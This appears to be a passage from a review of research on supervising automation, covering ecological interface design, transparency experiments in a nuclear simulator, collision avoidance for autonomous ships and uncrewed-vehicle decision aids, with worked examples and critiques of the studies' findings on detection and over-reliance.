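- Skill-based: operators should act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve's setting with a mouse. Small elements of the display should combine into larger ones in the same way that small movements combine into longer routines.
- Rule-based: each constraint of the work domain should have its own consistent visual cue.
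- Knowledge-based: the display should show the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy, so that operators can reason from the screen and need not hold the whole plant in their heads.

The second principle matters most. If a cue always follows the underlying constraint, an operator who simply reacts to it will often do what careful reasoning would have recommended. Vicente and Rasmussen support this with an old experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. Judgements by eye were rarely exact but always close. Arithmetic gave exact answers more often, but it also produced some extreme errors, and its results were more than ten times as spread out. Vicente and Rasmussen warn against generalising too far from this, and the advantage of perception depends on the designer choosing the right thing to make visible.

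### A leak in DURESS

Three equations describe each DURESS reservoir. Written out with the usual physics, and counting energy from 0 °C, they are:

Mass balance: dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) ÷ ρ

Energy balance: dE/dt = c × W_in × T_in + H − c × W_out × T

Temperature: T = E ÷ (ρ × c × V)

V is the volume of water, ρ is its density and E is the energy it stores. W_in and W_out are the flows in and out in kilograms per second, T_in is the temperature of the incoming water, H is the heater's power and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. The first equation gives the rate at which the volume should change. The second gives the rate at which the stored energy should change, as the incoming water and the heater add energy and the outflow removes it.

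The ecological display turns these equations into shapes. A four-sided figure that works like a funnel represents the mass balance, with the inflow as its top edge, the outflow as its bottom edge and the volume on its side. If the top is wider than the bottom, the volume should be rising, and the slope of the line between them shows how fast. A second funnel shows energy, with separate bars for the heater and the incoming water. Between the two funnels, a line runs from the energy level to a diagonal and then down to the temperature scale. The diagonal tilts as the volume changes, so the operator can see why the same energy gives a different temperature in a fuller tank.

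Suppose a reservoir holds 600 kg of water at 40 °C. Each second, 5 kg of water enters at 10 °C and 5 kg leaves. The specific heat of water, c, is about 4.2 kilojoules per kg per °C, so the heater must supply 630 kilowatts to hold the temperature. The reservoir then springs a leak of 1 kg a second.

| Kilograms a second | No leak | Leak | Leak, with a controller holding the level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
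| Measured inflow | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Measured outflow | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Change the balance predicts | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Change in the tank | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Unexplained loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without a controller, the level falls although the two flows match, and a watchful operator might spot this on ordinary gauges. The problem is harder to spot in the last column, where an automatic controller has increased the inflow to keep the level steady, the kind of masking Bainbridge described. The level is on target and both flows look ordinary, so an alarm may not sound. On the ecological display, however, the funnel is wider at the top than at the bottom, which means the level should be rising, but it is steady.

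Mass is still conserved, but the *measured* quantities no longer balance because some water is leaving by a route that has no meter.

The leak also affects the temperature. With the inflow at 6 kg a second and the heater unchanged, the reservoir would gradually cool from 40 °C to 35 °C. An operator with separate gauges might suspect the heater. The energy funnel would show that the heater is supplying as much heat as before and that more cold water is coming in. Vicente and Rasmussen describe the general pattern, in which a fault spreads upward through the hierarchy, from a component to the plant's goals, and the operator can follow it back down.

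They also expected users to learn from the display. Changing the volume disturbs the temperature, but changing the heater does not disturb the volume, so it is better to settle the volume first. In an earlier experiment with a similar plant, most participants had worked this out after 12 trials. Users of the ecological display could see the diagonal line tilt whenever the volume changed.

### Experiments with DURESS

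Vicente and Rasmussen argued in the 1990 paper that analysis should settle a display's content and experiments should test its form. That seems too strong, because analysis can show that a leak is detectable from the information on a screen, but not that people will detect it. The first experiment, from Vicente's doctoral thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, did test content. The thesis's literature review had found no earlier comparison between a display based on the abstraction hierarchy and any other kind.

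The experiment compared two displays of DURESS. One showed the component settings and the goal variables. The other also showed functional information from the higher levels of the hierarchy. Novices and experts in the theory of such systems watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds at a time, then recalled the final values and diagnosed the plant's state. In some trials the plant ran normally, in others it had a single fault, and in the rest it behaved in ways that broke the laws of physics. Participants had one session to get used to each display. They received no training in fault diagnosis and no feedback, and were not told which faults to expect.

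The fuller display improved diagnosis, but mainly among experts. People who diagnosed accurately also tended to remember the functional variables well, while memory for the physical variables was not significantly related to diagnosis. The fuller display looked the same on the impossible trials as on the others, but people remembered less, which suggests that they benefited from meaningful relations as well as from the graphics.

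The experiment supports showing the middle levels of the hierarchy to people who already understand the physics. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because the participants only watched short sequences and never had to control anything. In their account, Vicente and Rasmussen report which display did better but give no scores. They acknowledge that they had yet to show whether people without theoretical training would benefit after long practice.

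*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a study in which two groups ran an interactive version of the plant, DURESS II, for six months. One group used an ecological display and the other a traditional diagram of pipes and instruments, and they swapped displays only at the end. They started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with both routine and unusual faults. Overall, people with the ecological display noticed faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster.

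These results cover most of the steps from disclosure to intervention, which is rare. The study was also long enough that the advantage is unlikely to be just a novelty effect. But individuals differed substantially, so the average does not predict how a particular operator would do. In DURESS, the person sets the valves and heaters, so these experiments test how well people understand a plant, and only indirectly how well they supervise an automatic controller. Operators would need a different kind of display to see what the automation itself is doing.

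### Licensed operators at Halden

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested the method on a full-scale simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. This setting was much closer to a nuclear control room than a two-tank laboratory simulation is. The simulator reproduced a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor, and the six licensed crews came from the plant it copied. Two members of the team, Skraaning and Jamieson, later analysed the 737 MAX accidents as failures of transparency.

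Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The team had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side, so only the turbine operator's performance counted. The crews worked with three sets of displays:

- Traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels.
- Advanced displays kept the traditional diagrams and added small trend graphs and some graphics that process experts had chosen.
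- Ecological displays followed the principles above, with traditional displays for the parts of the plant they did not cover.

All three used the same alarms. The crews had six hours of training on the first day and another hour on the second, and then worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures could resolve the disturbances in only three of them. The team divided each scenario into a detection phase and a mitigation phase. In the detection phase, the first five to ten minutes, operators monitored the plant before any alarm had sounded. In the mitigation phase, which usually lasted 30 to 40 minutes, they dealt with the disturbance.

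Before the experiment, process experts wrote down what a good operator would do in each scenario. During the runs, an expert awarded up to three points for each item, and the score was the average. The operators also rated their workload, and the team statistically adjusted the scores for it.

Overall, the type of display made no significant difference (F = 0.99, p = 0.41). However, the three-way interaction between display, scenario and phase was significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variance. Operators scored clearly better with the ecological displays when they were monitoring for a disturbance that no procedure covered. In the other three combinations of scenario and phase, the differences between displays were negligible.

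These results partly fit the theory. Conventional displays were adequate for events the designers had foreseen. The advantage appeared before the alarm, when the operator had little besides the display to go on, the kind of situation for which Rasmussen had wanted a new method. But the theory also predicted an advantage in handling unforeseen events after the alarm, and the study found none. Lau and colleagues suggest that operators spent much of that phase carrying out plans rather than solving problems. They also note that the team had kept the traditional way of operating the controls, so the first of the three principles had little chance to help. Both explanations are reasonable, but Lau and colleagues offered them after seeing the results.

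The experiment is also small. Each crew used each display only once in each type of scenario, so a single scenario that happened to suit one display could have influenced the results. The expert who scored the operators could presumably see which displays they were using. And because the score averages many desirable actions, it does not show how many disturbances a crew would have missed. Still, few studies have tested licensed operators on a realistic plant, and Lau and colleagues cite a similar simulator study by Jamieson in the petrochemical industry that agreed with many of the laboratory findings.

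### Cost, sensors and people

Designing an ecological display takes a lot of analysis. Designers have to understand the system they are building well enough to identify every constraint that matters to the plant's goals. The Halden team covered one side of one plant and used older displays for the rest. Lau and colleagues say that such mixtures are common in industry, but that nobody had studied how well the two kinds of display work together. In aviation, instruments and training are heavily standardised. According to van Paassen and colleagues, designers there must at first add new displays to the existing ones, which gives pilots more to look at.

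Vicente and Rasmussen accept that the method isn't worth using everywhere. For work that mostly follows procedures, they recommend a rival method that models the operator's tasks and selects the data for each. The Halden results support this, since the ecological displays brought no measurable benefit when a procedure existed. Paying for the analysis is hard to justify to whoever controls the budget, because the case for it rests on events that are rare by definition.

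Sensors pose a more technical problem. Their readings are noisy, so the measured flows never balance perfectly, and the operator has to decide how large a gap indicates a fault. Some quantities can't be measured at all, though software can sometimes calculate them from others. A faulty sensor can also make the readings violate a constraint, just as a fault in the plant can.

The leak in DURESS shows how far the display can help with this. In the last column of the table, 1 kg a second is missing from the mass balance. The leaking water is at 40 °C, so 168 kilowatts are also missing from the energy balance. If there were no leak and the inflow meter read 1 kg a second too high, the mass balance would show the same gap. But the display would be counting an extra kilogram a second of water at 10 °C, so only 42 kilowatts would be missing. An operator could tell these two cases apart by comparing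 the balances. If the *outflow* meter read 1 kg a second too low, however, both gaps would be the same as for the leak, and somebody would have to check the tank.

An ecological display also limits what operators can find out, because its designer has decided which relations matter. As Vicente and Rasmussen write, "You have to trust the designer." A fault can make a new property important, and the display may not show it. They reply that mass and energy are still conserved during a fault, so operators always have some basis for control. This is a good answer for a plant, but it only works where such laws exist.

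The advantage also depends on who uses the display. In the first DURESS experiment, experts gained most, and large individual differences remained after six months of practice. Vicente and Rasmussen designed for experienced, rigorously trained operators, and they say that a display cannot replace that training. Most of this evidence is against buying an ecological display in order to employ less knowledgeable supervisors.

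### When no physical law applies

Models that assess loans or diagnose diseases have no equivalent of the mass balance. Ecological displays may still be possible for them, because Vicente and Rasmussen count a system's purposes and its legal and organisational policies as constraints. They write that, in principle, the kind of constraint does not matter as long as designers can describe it. They mention a library search system built on similar ideas, which its users liked, but leave open whether the method generalises. In *Ecological interface design and computer network management*, Duez and Vicente (2005) later applied the method to computer networks, where devices constantly join and leave. In air traffic control, designers have drawn the limits as a diagram of the manoeuvres that keep aircraft safely apart.

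Lending also has constraints that a display could show, though fewer than a process plant has. Suppose an applicant takes home €2,000 a month, has fixed costs of €1,500 and asks for a loan with monthly instalments of €600. They would be €100 short every month. A loan officer who saw this on a screen could reject a model's recommendation to approve the loan without knowing anything about the model. Lending decisions are also limited by the law, which bans the use of certain characteristics, and by the amount the bank can afford to lose.

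The leak shows up in DURESS because it breaks a relation that would otherwise hold. Most errors of a credit or diagnosis model are possible answers that happen to be false, so an ecological display would miss them, though it could catch impossible outputs. If the applicant earned €2,200, they could afford the loan with €100 to spare, but whether they would repay it depends on their health, their job and much else that a budget doesn't show. A model that wrongly predicts default in this case violates no constraint. In medicine, physiology rules out some recommendations, such as a dose that a patient's kidneys cannot clear, but a harmless mole and a melanoma are both possible on the same arm.

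Another option is to treat the model itself as the domain and display its structure. *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms* (Obolonkova, 2025), a master's thesis at Auckland University of Technology, proposes this for a language model that predicts people's occupations from text. Obolonkova explains the predictions with the post hoc method SHAP and measures "explanation contrastivity", or how clearly an explanation favours the predicted occupation over the alternatives. Most predictions scored between 0.8 and 1.0, which Obolonkova interprets as highly contrastive.

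The thesis then builds an abstraction hierarchy that connects the features and their contributions at the bottom to goals such as fairness at the top. One view of the resulting dashboard marks occupations where the data or the explanations are unbalanced, for example between men and women. Another shows the reasoning behind an individual prediction.

The view of whole groups is closer to an ecological display. If a model should treat men and women alike, a gap between them shows that this constraint has been broken, and an auditor could act on it. The view of a single prediction is less useful to a recruiter who wants to know whether the model is wrong about one person. SHAP contributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, even when the prediction is wrong. Obolonkova trained the classifier, analysed the domain and designed the display, but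 did not measure in any of these stages whether people caught more of the classifier's errors.

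## Nuclear crews and ship navigators shown what their automation is doing

An ecological display may not show the automation's activity, such as a controller opening a valve to keep a tank's level steady. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested whether professionals do better when they can see this activity. Under the principle, the operator's interface should directly show the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects.

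For the controller on the tank, this would mean showing which valve it operates (responsibility), how far it can open it (capability), what level it is aiming for (goal), that it is opening the valve now (activity) and how the flow has changed (effect). The original wording joins the five with "and/or", so a designer could arguably comply by showing just one. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues added inner workings and performance to the list. An experiment can only test a particular set of displays, so a principle this broad is hard to test as a whole.

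Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The research comes from Halden, where Lau and colleagues also tested ecological displays.

### Small automatic functions

In the first two experiments, the crews ran the plant themselves, alongside automatic functions that each act on particular equipment:

- An interlock blocks an action until certain conditions hold. For example, a pump may not start while its inlet valve is closed.
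- A controller keeps a quantity close to a target.
- A limitation stops a quantity from going beyond a set bound.
- A protection shuts equipment down when it is in danger.
- An automatic program carries out a fixed sequence of steps.

The comparison was between a traditional interface and a more transparent one, with either different crews using each or the same crews using both in turn. The transparent interface showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned, had separate screens for following controllers and programs in detail, and gave visual and spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

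According to a literature review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, operators with the transparent interface responded faster to both minor and major upsets, detected more process deviations and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also rated their tasks as less complex, so the extra information does not seem to have burdened them.

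In the first experiment, messages that told operators which equipment had failed, but not why, did not improve situation awareness. In the second, situation awareness improved when spoken messages also gave the reason. The operators rated their own awareness, though, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn that the questionnaire may measure confidence instead. The faster responses are better evidence because they don't depend on self-ratings.

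The first experiment may be weaker evidence than the second. Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, describe two Halden experiments that closely resemble this pair and are probably the same ones. Licensed operators handled two types of automation malfunction with either explicit graphical and verbal feedback or only implicit information. The first experiment showed no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but it suggested specific changes to the interface. The second showed a clear effect. According to Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, the Halden researchers later reanalysed their simulator experiments from 1997 to 2010. If the benefits in the first experiment appeared only in that reanalysis, they deserve less weight.

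### An agent that starts up the plant

In the third experiment, in 2009, procedure automation took control of the plant. This software, which Skraaning and Jamieson call "agent-oriented", carries out the steps of an operating procedure. The crew watched it start the plant from cold and intervened when it was interrupted. In the less transparent condition, operators had to infer its progress from the plant's readings. In the more transparent condition, they also had two displays showing the current step, any alerts, upcoming actions and a history of past ones.

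Slides by Jamieson, reproduced in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011), describe what appears to be the same agent. When an operator switched it to "Auto", it worked towards 50% reactor power. One display used circles to show the agent's planned activities, and another divided the start-up procedure into sectors. If a problem arose, such as a fault in the steam that seals the turbine, the agent paused and held the plant in its current state. The operator then had to resolve the problem and press "Continue".

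The table shows what happened when crews had the more transparent displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded only the direction of each effect, because the studies they reviewed reported statistics too inconsistently to compare effect sizes.

| | Small functions | Start-up agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crew's job | Operate the plant and respond to upsets | Watch the agent and intervene when it is interrupted |
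| Situation awareness | Unchanged in the first experiment, better in the second | Unchanged |
| Workload | Lower | Unchanged |
| Detecting deviations | Better | Worse |
| Verifying information | Better | Worse |
| Achieving goals | Better | Unchanged |

The agent displays left most measures unchanged, but operators noticed fewer deviations and checked less of the information in front of them. These were the only two measures that got worse, and both are central to oversight.

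### Why the benefit disappeared

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to agents. Skraaning and colleagues later cited the 2009 experiment as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. Van de Merwe and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the crews had to monitor the plant and the agent at once and the separate displays drew their attention.

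Distraction fits the results better than overload does, since the operators reported no increase in workload. But separate screens cannot be the whole explanation, because the transparent interface for the small functions also had separate screens.

Greater trust could also explain the drop in verification, since people who trust a machine more may check it less. Jamieson's slides report that the displays increased trust in the automation and that operators liked the design. Moving the agent's information onto the ordinary plant diagrams might solve the problem if the cause was distraction, but a neater display could make it worse if the cause was trust.

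Alternatively, the agent may have caused the decline in detection, and the displays merely failed to help. According to the slides, detection was worse in runs with the agent than in runs without it, whereas van de Merwe and colleagues link the decline to the displays. Wickens's lumberjack comparison would predict worse detection once the crew hands over the work, whatever is on the screen. In that case, removing the displays would not restore detection.

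Finally, the displays may have left out what operators most needed. According to the slides, they gave a good overview and helped operators predict what the agent would do, but its strategy was unclear when it paused, which was when the crew had to act. Giving reasons seems to have helped in the second experiment, but crews in the first experiment got no reasons and still performed better, according to the 2019 analysis.

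The experiments cannot settle this, because the third one changed the automation, the crew's job and the displays at once. A better test would give every crew the same agent and vary only whether its activity appears on separate screens or within the plant diagrams. Even so, the results show that operators' approval cannot be used as evidence that a display works, because these operators liked the displays but their detection did not improve.

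### A collision-avoidance system for ships

Ships that steer themselves would also have supervisors, possibly ashore. Van de Merwe, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, describes operators at a remote-control position who would monitor ships, assist them and take over when necessary. They could not look out of the ship's windows, so they would depend heavily on what the system shows them.

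According to the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe and colleagues first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding collisions, then developed the display in workshops with five. This approach was user-centred, but much of what the display showed was the system's own reasoning, as recommended in the model-centred account.

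Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, tested the result on 34 ship navigators, who had to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They saw 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input parameters.

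Greater transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. Complex traffic generally reduced the navigators' awareness, but transparency cancelled this effect for one component, their understanding of the situation. Navigators could follow the system's reasoning even in heavy traffic, when a supervisor is most likely to need help.

Part of this gain is unsurprising, since people who can see a system's reasoning should be better at answering questions about it. The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the results don't show whether a navigator would spot a bad manoeuvre and take over in time.

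### What the delay means at sea

Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic also slowed them at every level of transparency. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution in time-critical applications.

How much a delay matters depends on when it occurs. Suppose two ships approach each other head-on at 15 knots each, and reading the automation's reasoning takes an illustrative 20 seconds longer. The ships close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. When they are six miles apart, they have 12 minutes before they meet, and the extra reading takes less than 3% of that time. At half a mile, they have one minute, and the reading takes a third of it. Large ships respond slowly to the rudder, so it may already be too late to turn at that distance.

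The delay therefore matters little in open water if the system alerts the supervisor early. It is more serious in a crowded strait, or when another ship turns unexpectedly and the supervisor has to start again. Delays also add up. If four ships need attention at once, the last one waits an extra minute while the supervisor reads about the other three.

Showing the planned action first, and the reasoning only on request, would save time, but supervisors would skip the reasoning in the encounters where they are most hurried. They could then judge only whether the plan looks acceptable. Bainbridge had described the same problem in process plants. In a talk, van de Merwe (2023) asked at what point a supervisor's task becomes impossible, and whether the system should report when it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

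### Many small functions or one agent

A small automatic function is easy to show on a display. If an interlock is blocking a pump, a mark beside the pump can show the operator both the interlock and its effect at a glance. The explanation is usually short too, for example that the pump won't start because its inlet valve is closed. MCAS, which moved a single surface on the aircraft's tail, was a function of this kind.

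An agent that starts up a whole plant follows a plan, working on one system after another. Its activity has no single location on the plant diagram, so designers tend to give it a separate screen. The crew then has to work out which equipment each step concerns and also watch the equipment in case the agent has missed something.

Skraaning's list of automation failures includes cases where a component fails and the automation does not detect the failure and continues to pursue its general goal. A display of the agent's activity would then show a start-up going to plan. The evidence of trouble would be in the plant's own readings, so it is worrying that the Halden crews checked less. For this kind of failure, a display of the plant's constraints is more promising than a fuller account of what the agent is doing.

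Transparency helped the navigators understand the collision-avoidance system, even though it is also an agent. This is probably because the system reasoned about a few nearby ships and hazards, and because the navigators' only task was to interpret it, whereas the Halden crews also had to watch a reactor. Navigators with other duties might have done less well.

Jamieson's slides describe two ways to think about automation. If it is seen as a machine, the problem is that it is opaque, and designers should make it visible. If it is seen as an agent, the problem is that it works in isolation, and designers should make it "directable", meaning that people can steer what it does. The slides list ten requirements for an agent to be a good team player, taken from earlier work by Gary Klein, David Woods and others. Making its status and intentions obvious is only one of them. Others are helping to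 manage people's attention and limiting the effort that coordination takes, and the start-up agent seems to have done poorly on both. Its operators asked for more control over it, which a better view of its plan would not have given them.

Skraaning and colleagues doubt that operators will fully understand the most advanced automation. They suggest aiming for "attainable comprehension", in which a simplified rationale lets operators justify relying on an otherwise opaque system. They found no established method for designing this, and they argue that only realistic tests can show whether a transparent design works. The Halden researchers have since set up a smaller laboratory, where individual operators run a simulated small modular reactor and face failures that the automation masks or does not detect.

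## One operator and many uncrewed vehicles: transparency in levels

The navigators in van de Merwe's experiment had only one system to interpret, but armed forces want a single operator to supervise several uncrewed vehicles at once, such as drones, boats and ground robots. An operator who divides an hour equally among eight vehicles has seven and a half minutes for each, minus the time spent on radio messages and other duties. On the user-centred account, this shortage of attention is the designer's main problem, so the display should show only what the operator needs for each decision.

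Two models from US military research set out what an operator might need. Both began as proposals, and the experiments came later.

### Six kinds of information about a robot

Earlier researchers had mostly treated transparency as an explanation of a robot's odd behaviour or a figure for its reliability. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, argued that operators need more than that, and divided the information into six parts:

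- Intentional: what the robot is for and the general principles it follows, including whether it may override a human order.
- Task: its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors.
- Analytical: how it reaches its decisions.
- Environment: its picture of the terrain, the weather, hostile forces and time limits.
- Teamwork: which tasks belong to the robot, which belong to the person, and how much autonomy the robot has at the moment.
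- Human state: its estimate of the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue.

Suppose a search-and-rescue drone hovers over one spot for a long time. This makes sense if the display shows that the drone is checking a victim for signs of life, but it means something has gone wrong if the display shows that the drone is returning to base. The analytical part shows the operator that the drone combines satellite images with data from ground sensors, so an operator who hears that someone has tampered with the sensors can take over the navigation.

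Lyons does not expect all of this to fit on a screen. Training can cover the robot's purpose and how it makes decisions, which rarely change, leaving the display mainly for information that does change. The same reasoning supported describing MCAS in the 737 MAX manuals. But Lyons does not prioritise among the parts of the model, and an operator with eight vehicles cannot follow six kinds of information about each.

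### Goals, reasoning and outcomes

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed a shorter list for the US Army. They call the robot or software an "agent" and sort the information about it into three levels, modelled on the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and projecting.

| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
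| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Goals and actions | The agent's current state, goal, plan and progress | A dashed line for a proposed route, which becomes solid when the operator confirms it |
| 2. Reasoning | Why the agent chose this plan, and which constraints it considered | Vehicle icons that are larger the sooner a vehicle can arrive, and fainter the less its equipment suits the mission |
| 3. Outcomes | What the agent expects to happen, and how uncertain this is | A plan's chance of success, with a range around it |

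The icons can replace an explanation. If the agent sends a distant vehicle and leaves the nearest one idle, the operator can see that the nearest vehicle's icon is large, because the vehicle would arrive first, but faint, because it lacks the right equipment. The idea comes from designers who use ecological interface design, so the user-centred and ecology-centred accounts overlap here.

Uncertainty is harder to display, because people misjudge probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, a rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it removes four out of every five failures. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare numbers, but they acknowledge that the research on this is far from clear.

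They also say they do not expect transparency to increase trust. The aim is appropriate reliance, so an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Many of the later experiments collected trust ratings, but on this view a higher rating is not a success in itself.

### Steps or kinds of information

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues instead describe their levels as "simply different aspects" of transparency, and they suggest that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which updates the model, calls the levels independent but adds loops through which a change in one alters the others. The levels also overlap, since the 2014 version lists an agent's past performance under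 both reasoning and outcomes.

The question affects how to read the experiments, because most of them add each level to the ones before it. One group sees goals, another sees goals and reasoning, and a third sees goals, reasoning and predictions. If the third group does best, the predictions might have been enough without the reasoning. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence research agency, Bhaskara (2017) noted that nobody had tested the suggestion about operators in a hurry. Studies had also differed in whether the most transparent display added predicted outcomes, uncertainty or the age of a report.

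The levels of information also don't match the levels of awareness one to one. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor a simulated ground robot with one of three displays, each adding information to the one before, and found no difference in situation awareness. Selkowitz and colleagues did find a difference in a later experiment with a version of the same robot. Adding predictions helped people understand the robot's reasoning, which the level below is supposed to explain. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain.

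In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2022), Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey tested the levels separately. In their online game, 180 people defended cities against missiles, some of which were harmless. Each person saw one of six visual aids, two for each level. The paper concludes that level 1 aids were best for performance, but its two level 1 aids had different effects. When people had no help from an aiming agent, numbers showing which missile to shoot first raised the share of hits that were on real threats by five percentage points, while coloured shapes marking the threats lowered it by one. The content of a display seems to have mattered more than its level. These results fit better with treating the levels as a checklist of kinds of information than as steps towards more transparency.

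### One mission in the vehicle-choice task

Researchers at the University of Western Australia and their colleagues have studied a simple decision. In the version described by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a participant chooses which of two vehicles to send to search an area on a map. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant has 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other, Plan B. The Recommender is right 75% of the time, and participants learn in training that it is only "reasonably reliable".

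Each vehicle has scores for how much time it needs, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it uses. Lower scores are better, and each mission gives the three capabilities different weights. Four symbols on the map stand for environmental factors such as rain. One to three of them lie on a vehicle's path and change one of its scores by a stated amount, and the participant can ignore the rest.

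In this invented mission, time matters most, and rain on the first vehicle's path adds 8 to its time.

| Capability | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to destination | 80% | 20, or 28 with the rain | 24 |
| Discoverability | 10% | 12 | 15 |
| Fuel consumption | 10% | 30 | 27 |
| Weighted total | | 20.2, or 26.6 with the rain | 23.4 |

Vehicle 2 is the better choice, but the Recommender misses the rain and proposes vehicle 1.

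On the low-transparency display, the participant sees the map, the original scores, the weights and the recommendation. A table has taller rows for the capabilities that the Recommender weights more heavily. The display doesn't show whether the recommendation accounts for the rain, so the participant has to notice the rain, add 8 to 20 and compare the result with 24.

The high-transparency display also marks which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each capability. Three bar graphs show the scores it calculated. Above each bar, a symbol appears for each factor the Recommender included, with the amount added or subtracted for that factor. In the time graph, vehicle 1's bar stands at 20, inside a green border marking it as better, but has no rain symbol above it. A participant who has seen the rain on the map can tell that the Recommender left it out. If the Recommender had included the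 rain but miscalculated its effect, the symbol would appear with the wrong number.

A plan that contains a mistake can still be the right choice. If the rain had added only 2, for example, vehicle 1 would still have been faster. The researchers put harmless mistakes like this into a tenth of the missions with correct advice, so that participants could not simply reject every plan that contained a mistake.

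With the high-transparency display, participants can discover that the system missed the rain only by comparing the graph with the map and noticing that the rain is missing from the graph. The graph alone shows a neat calculation that supports the wrong vehicle.

### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave this task to 131 students, who each completed 100 missions with each display. With high transparency, the students accepted more of the right advice, and the effect was large (partial eta squared of 0.34, where 0.14 counts as large). They also made correct decisions faster, reported a lower workload, and rated the system as more trustworthy and usable. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

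The higher hit rate alone accounts for the rise in sensitivity (d′) and the shift in response bias (c) towards agreeing with the Recommender. Participants in this experiment relied on wrong advice about as much with greater transparency as with the low-transparency display, although the paper warns that transparency may lead people to over-rely on such advice.

Other experiments give the warning more support. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) also had people manage several uncrewed vehicles. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, greater transparency in that experiment made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong.

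In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could pay a small amount to check the automation's advice with a calculator. Greater transparency made them check less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time, but for human oversight it is a benefit only if the skipped checks would have revealed no errors. Unlike greater transparency, higher financial stakes led participants to check more and reject more wrong advice.

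*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best result for error detection. College students chose between an agent's recommended plan and an alternative. The basic display showed only the plans. A second display added the agent's reasoning, and a third also added its uncertainty, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The table uses rates from Bhaskara's 2017 review. The values of d′ and c are rough because they come from group averages.

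| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

The reasoning helped operators both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Adding information about uncertainty made almost no difference to how often they accepted right advice, but they rejected wrong advice 14 percentage points more often. Response times and workload stayed about the same.

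One likely reason transparency helped people catch errors here but not in the 2024 study is that Mercado and colleagues kept the supporting information accurate even when the recommendation was wrong. A participant who read it carefully had sound evidence against a bad plan. In the vehicle-choice task, the graphs repeat the Recommender's mistakes, and the evidence of those mistakes is on the map. Real systems are probably closer to the vehicle-choice task, because a machine that has missed something usually cannot display it.

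Stowers and colleagues (2020) repeated Mercado's experiment with a slightly different screen, which displayed predictions and uncertainty separately. According to the 2018 update of the model, people again performed best with the most information, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contradict this, listing the study among those that found no increase in decision time. Even the least transparent display included the agent's reasoning, so the experiment tested the effect of adding predictions and uncertainty but not the effect of showing the reasoning.

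The effect of transparency may also depend on how reliable operators believe the machine to be. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants knew before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew the machine was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people did not examine the extra information closely when they expected the advice to be right. If so, transparency will help operators less as machines become more reliable.

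### Complacency in a convoy

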